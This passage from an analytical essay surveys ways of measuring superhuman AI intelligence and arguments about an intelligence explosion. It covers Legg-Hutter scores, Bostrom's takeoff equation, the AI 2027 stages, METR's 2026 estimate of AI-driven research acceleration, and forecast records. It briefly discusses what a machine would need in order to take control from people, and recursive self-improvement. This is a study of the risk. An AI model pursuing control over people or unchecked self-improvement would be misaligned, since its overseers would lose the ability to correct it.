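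At the top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had described earlier. AIXI considers every possible environment consistent with its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. By definition, no agent can score higher. But nobody knows where people belong on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialized for handling information from the human senses.

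The ceiling also makes it hard to tell from the score how far a machine is above humans. If people scored 60% as high as AIXI, no machine could be twice as intelligent as people by this measure, even if it far outperformed them at every difficult task.

### Uncomputable, and dependent on the machine

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's intelligence score exactly, because no program can find the complexity of every environment. They reply that the score is a definition of intelligence, not a test. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one without any pattern, although they can check for only some of the patterns it might contain.

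A practical test would have to use a sample of environments and a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. The C-Test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, shows that this is possible for simpler problems. Its measure of complexity includes a program's running time as well as its length. People taking the test give the next letter in a sequence. The sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m) has a complexity of 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (the answer is d) has a complexity of 14. People's results looked reasonable, but the test only covers completing sequences, whereas universal intelligence is about acting in an environment.

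A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, an idealized computer that runs the programs. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, enough to translate between the two, but even 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. If another machine gave chess a complexity of 3 bits and the alternating game 10, the chess program in the example would score 0.125 and the learner 0.013.

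*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, proves that an AIXI designed for one reference machine can score as close as you like to the lowest possible score on another. Legg and Hutter had suggested allowing only very simple reference machines. They expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they had no elegant way to choose a single machine.

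The score also depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex than that, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. In the two-environment example, raising the learner's reward in the alternating game from 0.80 to 0.81 would add more to its score than making it perfect at chess.

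Legg and Hutter can fairly answer that an agent with a very high score must be good at learning, since it does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. That makes the score a plausible sign of generality. It is a much worse measure of how far a machine has surpassed people, because two agents could differ enormously in their skill at science or politics and still have nearly the same score.

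### Squirrels and chimpanzees

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, thinks no such scale exists. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". If intelligence had only one dimension, zoologists could rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas from least to most intelligent. They can measure many kinds of animal thinking but have no single measure that would produce such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other kinds of thinking.

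Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. After two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task that person does. But trade-offs only limit what a designer can do with a given amount of resources. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a company can keep adding computers, so a general system might beat a human specialist by being much bigger.

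Kelly also asks what evidence there is that people aren't already at the limit of intelligence. Chess provides some, since programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best players. But this evidence covers only one dimension of intelligence, and we can infer little from it about how much room there is in others.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article for IEEE Spectrum, Russell accepts part of Kelly's premise. He agrees that people can't be ranked in strict order of intelligence, and says it is meaningless to compare AlphaGo's intelligence with that of Google's search engine. But he returns to an example from the interview with Ford, that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, even though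 chimpanzees survive only because people allow it.

Kelly could reply that this shows people have more power than chimpanzees, and that a mix of language, planning and cooperation explains the difference without any overall quantity of intelligence. This would support the claim about measurement, but not the conclusion Kelly draws from it, that fears of a takeover rest on a myth. To take control from people, a machine would need an advantage in the abilities that matter for control, not a higher total score.

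### More intelligent, but by how much?

Russell also points out that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standards. In this kind of ranking, which mathematicians call a partial order, one system ranks above another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. If each is better on some dimension, neither ranks above the other.

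Suppose intelligence had only two dimensions and a person scored 10 on both. A machine that scored 11 and 100 would rank above the person, but one that scored 9 and 100 would not, even though its average would be much higher than the person's.

The machine with 11 and 100 also has a higher combined score than the person under any weighting that counts both dimensions, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. With equal weights, its combined score is 55.5, more than five times the person's 10. If the first dimension counts for 90% of the total, its score is 19.9, only about twice the person's.

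"More intelligent than people" can be a definite claim once someone has listed the dimensions, but "five times as intelligent" also requires deciding how much weight each dimension gets. The list needs a justification too, because people don't rank above chimpanzees if it includes short-term memory for digits. Someone worried about losing control to machines has a reason to leave that ability out, but a psychologist studying memory doesn't.

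A machine can also go from worse than people at everything to better at everything without ever being equal to them. In between, it is better at some things and worse at others, so it ranks neither above nor below people. Frontier models in late 2026 were at this stage.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single score for general intelligence would be arbitrary. One model might put a system at 3.56, they write, but another model, about as plausible, will always give a very different result. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failings in ways that people don't. A bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. Nor does a high IQ score prove that a machine has broad ability.

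The weights matter less when a system that is better at one thing is usually better at others, because most reasonable weightings then put systems in roughly the same order. A single scale seems to work fairly well for comparing AI models with one another, but it works badly for comparing them with people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found this when it included common-sense tests in its single scale, which then placed average people above experts.

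Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages over AI as long as brains and AI have different designs. Their argument about measurement doesn't establish this. Different designs explain why brains and AI have different weaknesses, but engineers can work on an AI system's weaknesses one by one.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that AI research should stop using human-level performance as its target. They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead, which they define as the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

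They argue that people seem general only because they don't notice what they can't do. Evolution made people good at seeing, moving and planning, which mattered for survival, and much worse at many tasks that didn't. They also think specialists will beat generalists given the same resources, so an AI built only to fold proteins should do it better than one that also has to fold laundry.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to an earlier version of the argument about people, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis separates general intelligence from universal intelligence. He argues that a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both points can be true, since Hassabis is describing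 what a brain could do in principle, while the reply is about what it can do in a lifetime.

Speed of learning is a useful measure because it can still compare systems that surpass the best human, and it puts a number on the difference, which "far more intelligent" does not. If two systems start with the same knowledge and hardware, and one reaches a given standard in an hour while the other takes a day, the first learned 24 times as fast.

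The number applies to only one task and depends heavily on the conditions. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in four hours, for example, but it used 5,000 chips to generate its games. That is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. Combining speeds across tasks again requires choosing weights, since one system might learn bookkeeping in a minute and surgery in ten years, while another takes a month to learn each. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks outside human ability to those with "utility". They don't define the word and say that the choice of definition hardly affects their argument, but it would affect the measurement because it determines which tasks count.

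Their case for specialists also has to account for the frontier models of late 2026, which write software, answer medical questions and prove mathematical conjectures. The best defense is that many large models send different inputs to different parts of the network, so a system that looks general from outside may be a collection of specialists. But then the specialization is in how engineers build the system, and the system as a whole can still be general.

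### General over which tasks?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies a task distribution, a measure of performance, and limits on resources such as computing power and time. A task distribution is a list of possible tasks with the probability of each. Majumdar sets nine conditions for AGI, including breadth, the ability to transfer skills between tasks, and accurate confidence in its own answers.

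Majumdar's central theorem is that a system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses two distributions, one with all the probability on a task the system does well and the other with all of it on a task the system does badly. The conclusion also holds without these single-task distributions, which arguably shouldn't count because nobody who calls a system general means that it does one task. For example, a system might pass on a broad mix of office work and fail on an equally broad mix of housework.

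Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can stop a system from being AGI. This is true only of a system that barely passes. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks. If a share *s* of the new distribution goes to a task the system always fails, a system that used to fail on a share *f* now fails on

(1 − *s*) × *f* + *s*

A system that used to fail on 1% of tasks stays within the limit until the new task makes up just over 4% of the total, while one that used to fail on 4.9% exceeds it once the new task makes up about 0.1%.

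A system that beats people on every task in the family scores higher than they do, whatever probabilities the tasks are given. As with the partial order, this comparison needs no weights, but someone still has to choose which tasks to include.

### Grading the definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, doesn't try to find the correct definition of AGI. The paper, published in June, grades five families of definitions on how well they would let independent judges settle whether a system has reached AGI:

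| Family, with an example | Clear test | Breadth | Says whether autonomy is required | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people on many tasks (a general type) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Does most paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of ability (DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
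| Matches an educated adult's mental abilities (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learns new skills efficiently (François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones then applies these families of definitions to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance can support the claim if judges accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. Definitions based on an educated adult's abilities don't support it, because the systems tested in 2025 had serious weaknesses, particularly in long-term memory. Definitions based on efficient learning don't either, because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. Those results are too old to show whether the models of late 2026 are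 AGI, but they show how the same system can qualify under one definition and not another.

The paper also covers who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict and who can change the rules. OpenAI, for example, wrote the definition in its own charter and doesn't disclose who has the authority to revise it. A company's interest in the verdict is a good reason for someone else to decide whether a system has met the company's definition, though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

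Aguilera Briones chose the families, wrote the criteria and assigned the grades alone, so another judge might grade them differently. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and publishes the rules so that others can apply them. The last two families also receive identical grades, although one measures a broad set of abilities and the other measures how efficiently a system learns. The grades are therefore more useful for finding what a definition leaves vague than for choosing between definitions. They also cover only one threshold, and a definition could score well on all five criteria without measuring anything beyond it.

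### Measuring people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to the usual comparison between an AI system working alone and a person working alone. They think it encourages developers to build replacements for people, and would instead measure how much more people can achieve with AI than without it. They would still test AI systems alone as a quick check, then use simulated people to try out ways of working together, and save tests with real people for systems close to release.

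The best AI system isn't always the best one for people to work with. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study which found that making an AI system more accurate can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when a more complex system will be wrong. In another study, non-experts who used a language model for feedback on their own writing wrote nearly as well as experts. When experts let the model write the first draft, their work got worse because they stuck too closely to the draft.

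A large Swedish trial measured how well radiologists and AI work as a team. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women screened for breast cancer. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the news service ecancer.

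These results are useful to a hospital deciding whether to give its radiologists AI. They don't show whether the AI is better than a radiologist, because the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone. The radiologists might have corrected many of its mistakes, or they might have overruled it when it was right.

Kulveit and colleagues propose a software experiment that would separate these effects. Some programmers would work alone to fix real problems in open-source projects, others would work alongside an AI system, and others would hand work back and forth with one. The AI would also attempt the problems alone. Researchers would record how many problems each group solved and how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test the programmers without AI before and after the experiment to see whether the programmers had learned anything.

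Such experiments cost more than running a benchmark, and the results depend on the participants' skill at working with AI. Simulated people would be cheaper, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that current ones probably don't reproduce human tiredness, emotions and biases well enough to replace real participants.

A critic could also object that people will have nothing to add once machines are far better than humans. The experiment could detect this because it compares the teams with the AI working alone. If the AI alone did as well as the teams, the people would no longer be improving the result, but the comparison wouldn't show how far ahead of them the machine was.

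## What is supposed to carry AI far beyond human level, and how fast?

Chess programs went far past the best players because people kept improving them. Many writers expect general AI to go far past people because machines will take over the work of improving machines. I. J. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. For more than half a century nobody could check the idea against data, but by late 2026 researchers had begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

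### Good's argument, step by step

Good needed only a few sentences for the argument. With its steps separated, and one unstated step added, it runs:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
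4. Each gain in ability makes the next gain at least as easy.
5. Machine ability therefore rises rapidly and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The explosion doesn't follow from the other steps alone, although Good, who left out the fourth, thought it "unquestionably" would. Suppose people have an ability of 100, the first machine has 150, and each later machine adds half as much ability as the one before it did. The next three have 175, 187.5 and 193.75. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 200. If each machine were instead 10% better than the last, a hundred generations would multiply ability by nearly 14,000.

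The time it takes to design each generation of AI matters as much as the size of the gains. If the first generation took a week, and each later one took twice as long as the one before, the eleventh alone would take almost 20 years.

Good guessed that doubling the cost of a human-level machine would make it ultraintelligent, which suggests that he expected gains near human level to be cheap. But his guess covers only one step. Similarly, if the human range is narrow, a human-level machine would soon get past Einstein, but the gains after that could still be hard.

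### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom dealt with the missing step by separating the effort that goes into improving a system from the difficulty of improving it. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on his book, gives the equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power (*O*) is the effort people and machines put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance (*R*) is how hard it is to do so. The system's intelligence (*I*) increases at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

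Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, effort should grow with its intelligence, so let *O* = *cI*, where *c* is a constant. If difficulty stays constant, the system improves at a rate of (*c*/*R*) × *I*. Its intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If difficulty grows in proportion to intelligence, so that *R* = *kI*, the two *I*s cancel and the rate is *c*/*k*. The system then gains the same amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

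In all four cases in the table, the system starts with an intelligence of 1 and initially improves at a rate of 1 per year.

| As intelligence grows, difficulty | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion to it | 1.09 | Infinite | – |
| Stays constant | 1.09 | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
| Grows with its square root | 1.09 | 2.25 | 36 |
| Grows in proportion to it | 1.08 | 2 | 11 |

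After a month the four systems are almost identical, so a short record of rapid improvement can't show which kind of growth is under way.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that Bostrom said treating intelligence as one-dimensional was a simplification and meant his equations "for illustration only". In one of his examples, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom adds that the difficulty of improving a system couldn't stay constant as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, and might start rising sooner.

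Bostrom calls the passage from human level to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but one participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion found his argument weak. Bostrom expected improving the system to be easy partly because there would already be computers ready to run new software and written knowledge ready for a machine to read. The participant answered that a system can use up each of these stocks only once, and that developers had probably used up both already. If so, Bostrom's argument depends almost entirely on growth in the effort put into improving the system.

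### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom describes three forms that a superintelligence could take:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organization across many general fields.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

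Anyone with a human-level program could achieve the first two, greater speed and more copies, by buying faster computers or more of them, without a new idea about intelligence. Bostrom calculates that a mind running a million times as fast as a person's would do a thousand years of thinking in one working day. Copying is even easier to imagine, because a company that has trained an AI system can run as many copies as its computers have room for.

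Quality superintelligence requires discovering how to make a better mind. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would presumably still not learn algebra, and neither would a thousand chimpanzees. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so a fast enough human-level researcher might make that discovery. Nobody knows how much research it would take.

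Speed also has an obvious limit, because thinking faster doesn't shorten physical experiments. To a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a person, a one-day laboratory test would seem to last 27 years.

### AI 2027 and its stages

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells the story of an American company that automates its own research and builds a superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the scenario's original forecasting model that December, defines the stages more exactly:

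| Stage | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace an AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman coder | As productive as the project would be if all its coders matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Fully automates AI research and makes all human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
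| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Unlike "far" and "greatly", the last definition uses differences among people as a unit for measuring the distance beyond them. It also sets a high bar. In chess, if a typical professional is rated 2200 and the best human 2882, the gap is 682 points, and a superintelligent player would need a rating of about 4250. The best program of 2020, rated 3558, was only half that far above the best human. Most tasks, though, have nothing like an Elo rating for measuring the gap.

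Automated coders let a project build experiments much faster, until it runs short of computing power for them. From then on, progress depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Once AI has better taste than any person, human researchers no longer matter, and what happens next depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

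The group's 2025 scenario put the whole path from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. The December model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the most similar version of the earlier model. New estimates of trends, such as how fast AI was mastering longer tasks, accounted for only about one year of the five-year delay. Two more years came from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and from counting the computing power that experiments use.

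The other two years came largely from an error about diminishing returns. In the old model, software progress did not get harder as it advanced, so if AI doubled the research a company got done, progress would run twice as fast forever. The forecasters had built in this assumption without realizing it, and it is close to the step that Good left out.

The speed of the later stages depends on the same question. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, with only research taste improving, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months in the old model and 13 years in the new one. More computing power and better coding would shorten the 13-year figure.

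The results vary widely around the median. Doublings got faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in some others the explosion stalled until the project had more computing power. The estimate of how quickly taste improves is based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures, and those speeds have varied enormously. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within one year and a 60% chance within three.

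### Gradual accounts

Good's argument begins with a machine that is already better than everyone at everything, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, begins earlier. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will have built a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Economic growth would therefore speed up before superintelligence arrived. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in one year.

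This is slow only compared with the alternative. World output takes about 23 years to double at 3% growth a year, and doubling in four years would require 19% growth a year.

People who expect a sudden jump often point to human evolution, in which a modest change to an ape's brain produced a species that went to the moon. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so a large gain could come suddenly when a change happened to produce it. Engineers, he argues, deliberately look for useful abilities, so they should find partial versions first. This reply is persuasive for products that companies can sell, but less so for abilities that nobody has thought to test or that a company uses only internally.

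Tom Davidson turned the gradual view into a numerical model in 2023. It divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) an AI needs to do all of them than to do 20% of them. Each task AI takes over speeds up work on the rest, so progress accelerates long before any machine matches people at everything. According to AI Futures Project, the model gave a date of 2040 for AGI with Davidson's original settings, but newer data on computing power and software move it to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

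Progress is more gradual before AI reaches human level than after. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model of Davidson's, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating.

### What could hold it back?

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that a mind can't be much more capable than its environment allows. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, he wrote, would probably not survive for long. He also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom change the world, because what they can do depends on their circumstances and on the knowledge and tools others have built up. On this view, civilization improves itself, which no single mind can do alone.

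An AI company's system already has most of that environment. It can read what people have written, write programs and run experiments on thousands of chips. Environment also can't explain every difference in ability, since chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to read.

Chollet's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that discoveries must be getting more difficult, because the number of scientists has grown exponentially while science has advanced at a roughly steady pace. Suppose the pace stays steady when the number of researchers doubles every 20 years. If AI doubled the research workforce every year instead, progress would eventually settle at about 20 times the old pace. That would be a dramatic change, but still a steady advance rather than an explosion, and it would last only as long as the workforce kept doubling.

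Hendrycks's textbook raises the objection that physical experiments take time however fast a machine can think. If experiments take up 30% of the time in a research project and nothing can shorten them, even instant thinking would make the project only 3.3 times as fast. A better researcher might need fewer experiments, run more at once or replace some with simulations, but this would do little to shorten a study of how a drug affects people over five years.

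AI research avoids part of the problem because its experiments run on computers, but those experiments still have to wait for chips. AI Futures Project suggests that a company with a huge number of automated researchers could turn to research questions that need more thought and less computing power. Nobody knows how many such questions exist.

Human work can be a bottleneck too. Kwa, who works at METR, considers a team for which coding and other work are equally necessary and neither can replace the other. If coding takes half the team's time, even free, instant code can only double the team's output. A study found this bottleneck in ordinary software work, according to an October Ars Technica report summarized in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). AI agents wrote more code, but people had to review it, and the companies didn't ship more software.

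In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations will set the pace at which society changes. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They treat this bottleneck as a reason to ask how testing could become faster, since rules and institutions can also change. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet.

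An intelligence explosion could begin without any of those institutions, because a company improving its own models doesn't need a regulator's approval for each experiment or customers willing to reorganize their work. So the argument applies more to how quickly a superintelligence would cure diseases than to how quickly one would appear.

Kapoor and colleagues have a separate reason to doubt that AI is close to automating its own research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. The rejections are direct evidence about research taste, an ability that the later stages of *AI 2027* depend on. But AI could still contribute substantially to research that people direct, which is how companies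 mostly used it in 2026.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. A follow-up showed some signs of a speedup, but METR had cut the pay, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought developers were probably getting more help from AI by early 2026, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

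Asking people how much AI speeds up their work is easier but unreliable. The developers in the 2025 experiment believed that AI had made them faster. METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and people's difficulty in judging their own speedup.

Much stronger evidence arrived in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

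| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast has the AECI score grown since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate? | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| How much does the answer vary with the method of analysis? | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| What if the data include other developers' models? | 1.4 times |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% |

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

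The 80% figure matters most for an intelligence explosion and is also the hardest to check. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR's team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025.

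Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are one factor in faster AI progress. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and the best explanation was that reasoning models had been improving two to three times as fast as other models. People could have produced that acceleration by finding a better way to train AI, without AI doing any of the research.

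Public data alone are weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that released models may show a single jump, with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The faster trend becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Anthropic wrote in a public document in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document.

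Doubling a company's progress takes far more than doubling its researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. **Better methods are only part of progress.** The rest comes from using more computing power to train models. If each normally contributes half, then doubling overall progress without extra computing power requires methods to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
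2. **Researchers' work is only part of finding better methods.** They also need computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' work. Tripling the rate then takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times.
3. **Good ideas run out faster.** After several months of rapid progress, researchers have used up more of the easy improvements, so keeping up the pace takes still more work.

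Cotra estimates a speedup of about ten times, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. It would be as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside. That is worth more than having ten times as many employees, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra's estimate rests on a chain of assumptions, and the staff's is the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

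METR's result supports the part of Bostrom's equation about effort. If the 80% estimate is roughly right, the effort going into AI research has started to grow with AI's own ability. The result is much weaker evidence about the other part, difficulty. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra's last step implies that a constant tenfold boost would not keep progress at twice the old pace, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the pace steady. Another year or two of data would show whether the pace is still rising.

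### Forecasts after the measurements

The *AI 2027* forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly, in both directions. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a note from May 2025 already made Lifland's estimates noticeably later. The main changes since then are:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | From automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder in about 2032 |
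| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 instead of late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change partly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. He had changed his judgment of what the measurements mean, which shows how much the method depends on such judgments. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. It adds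 two other methods, one extrapolating AI's effect on programmers' speed and the other extrapolating AI companies' revenue.

METR's November assessment was the biggest reason for the latest change. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. Several simple extrapolations they tried put a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

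The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several start from the same company's data. A model whose latest forecast was so far off is also an odd guide to the following year, and the forecasters say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why it was wrong. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

Two founders of DeepMind also expect human-level AI soon, though they define it differently. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg has used the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. AI Futures Project notes that since 2001 he has given roughly even odds of human-level AI by 2028, so the new figure is a modest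 increase.

Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, or by about 2028 or 2029. Hassabis counts a system as AGI only if it has the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human could pass that test, so a system could meet Legg's standard years before it met this one. Neither man's forecast gives a date for superintelligence.

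## How have these accounts held up?

The dates in some of the older forecasts have now passed. A forecast can fail only if it includes a date and a criterion for success, and many famous statements about superhuman machines have neither. The best exceptions are surveys in which AI researchers predicted when machines would be able to do dozens of specific tasks.

### What researchers expected in 2016

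*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the best known of these surveys. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so only 24 to 52 people judged each of the 32 tasks. Some gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within a set number of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast.

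A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not any of them tried. The table gives eight of the tasks:

| Task and main conditions | 50% date | Situation by late 2026 | Does this settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 2022 | Robots still failed at most household tasks | Not fully; probably too early |
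| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, seeing only the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players in 2019 | No; the test requires the best players |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person, for most kinds of text and most popular languages | 2024 | Probably met | No; nobody knows when |
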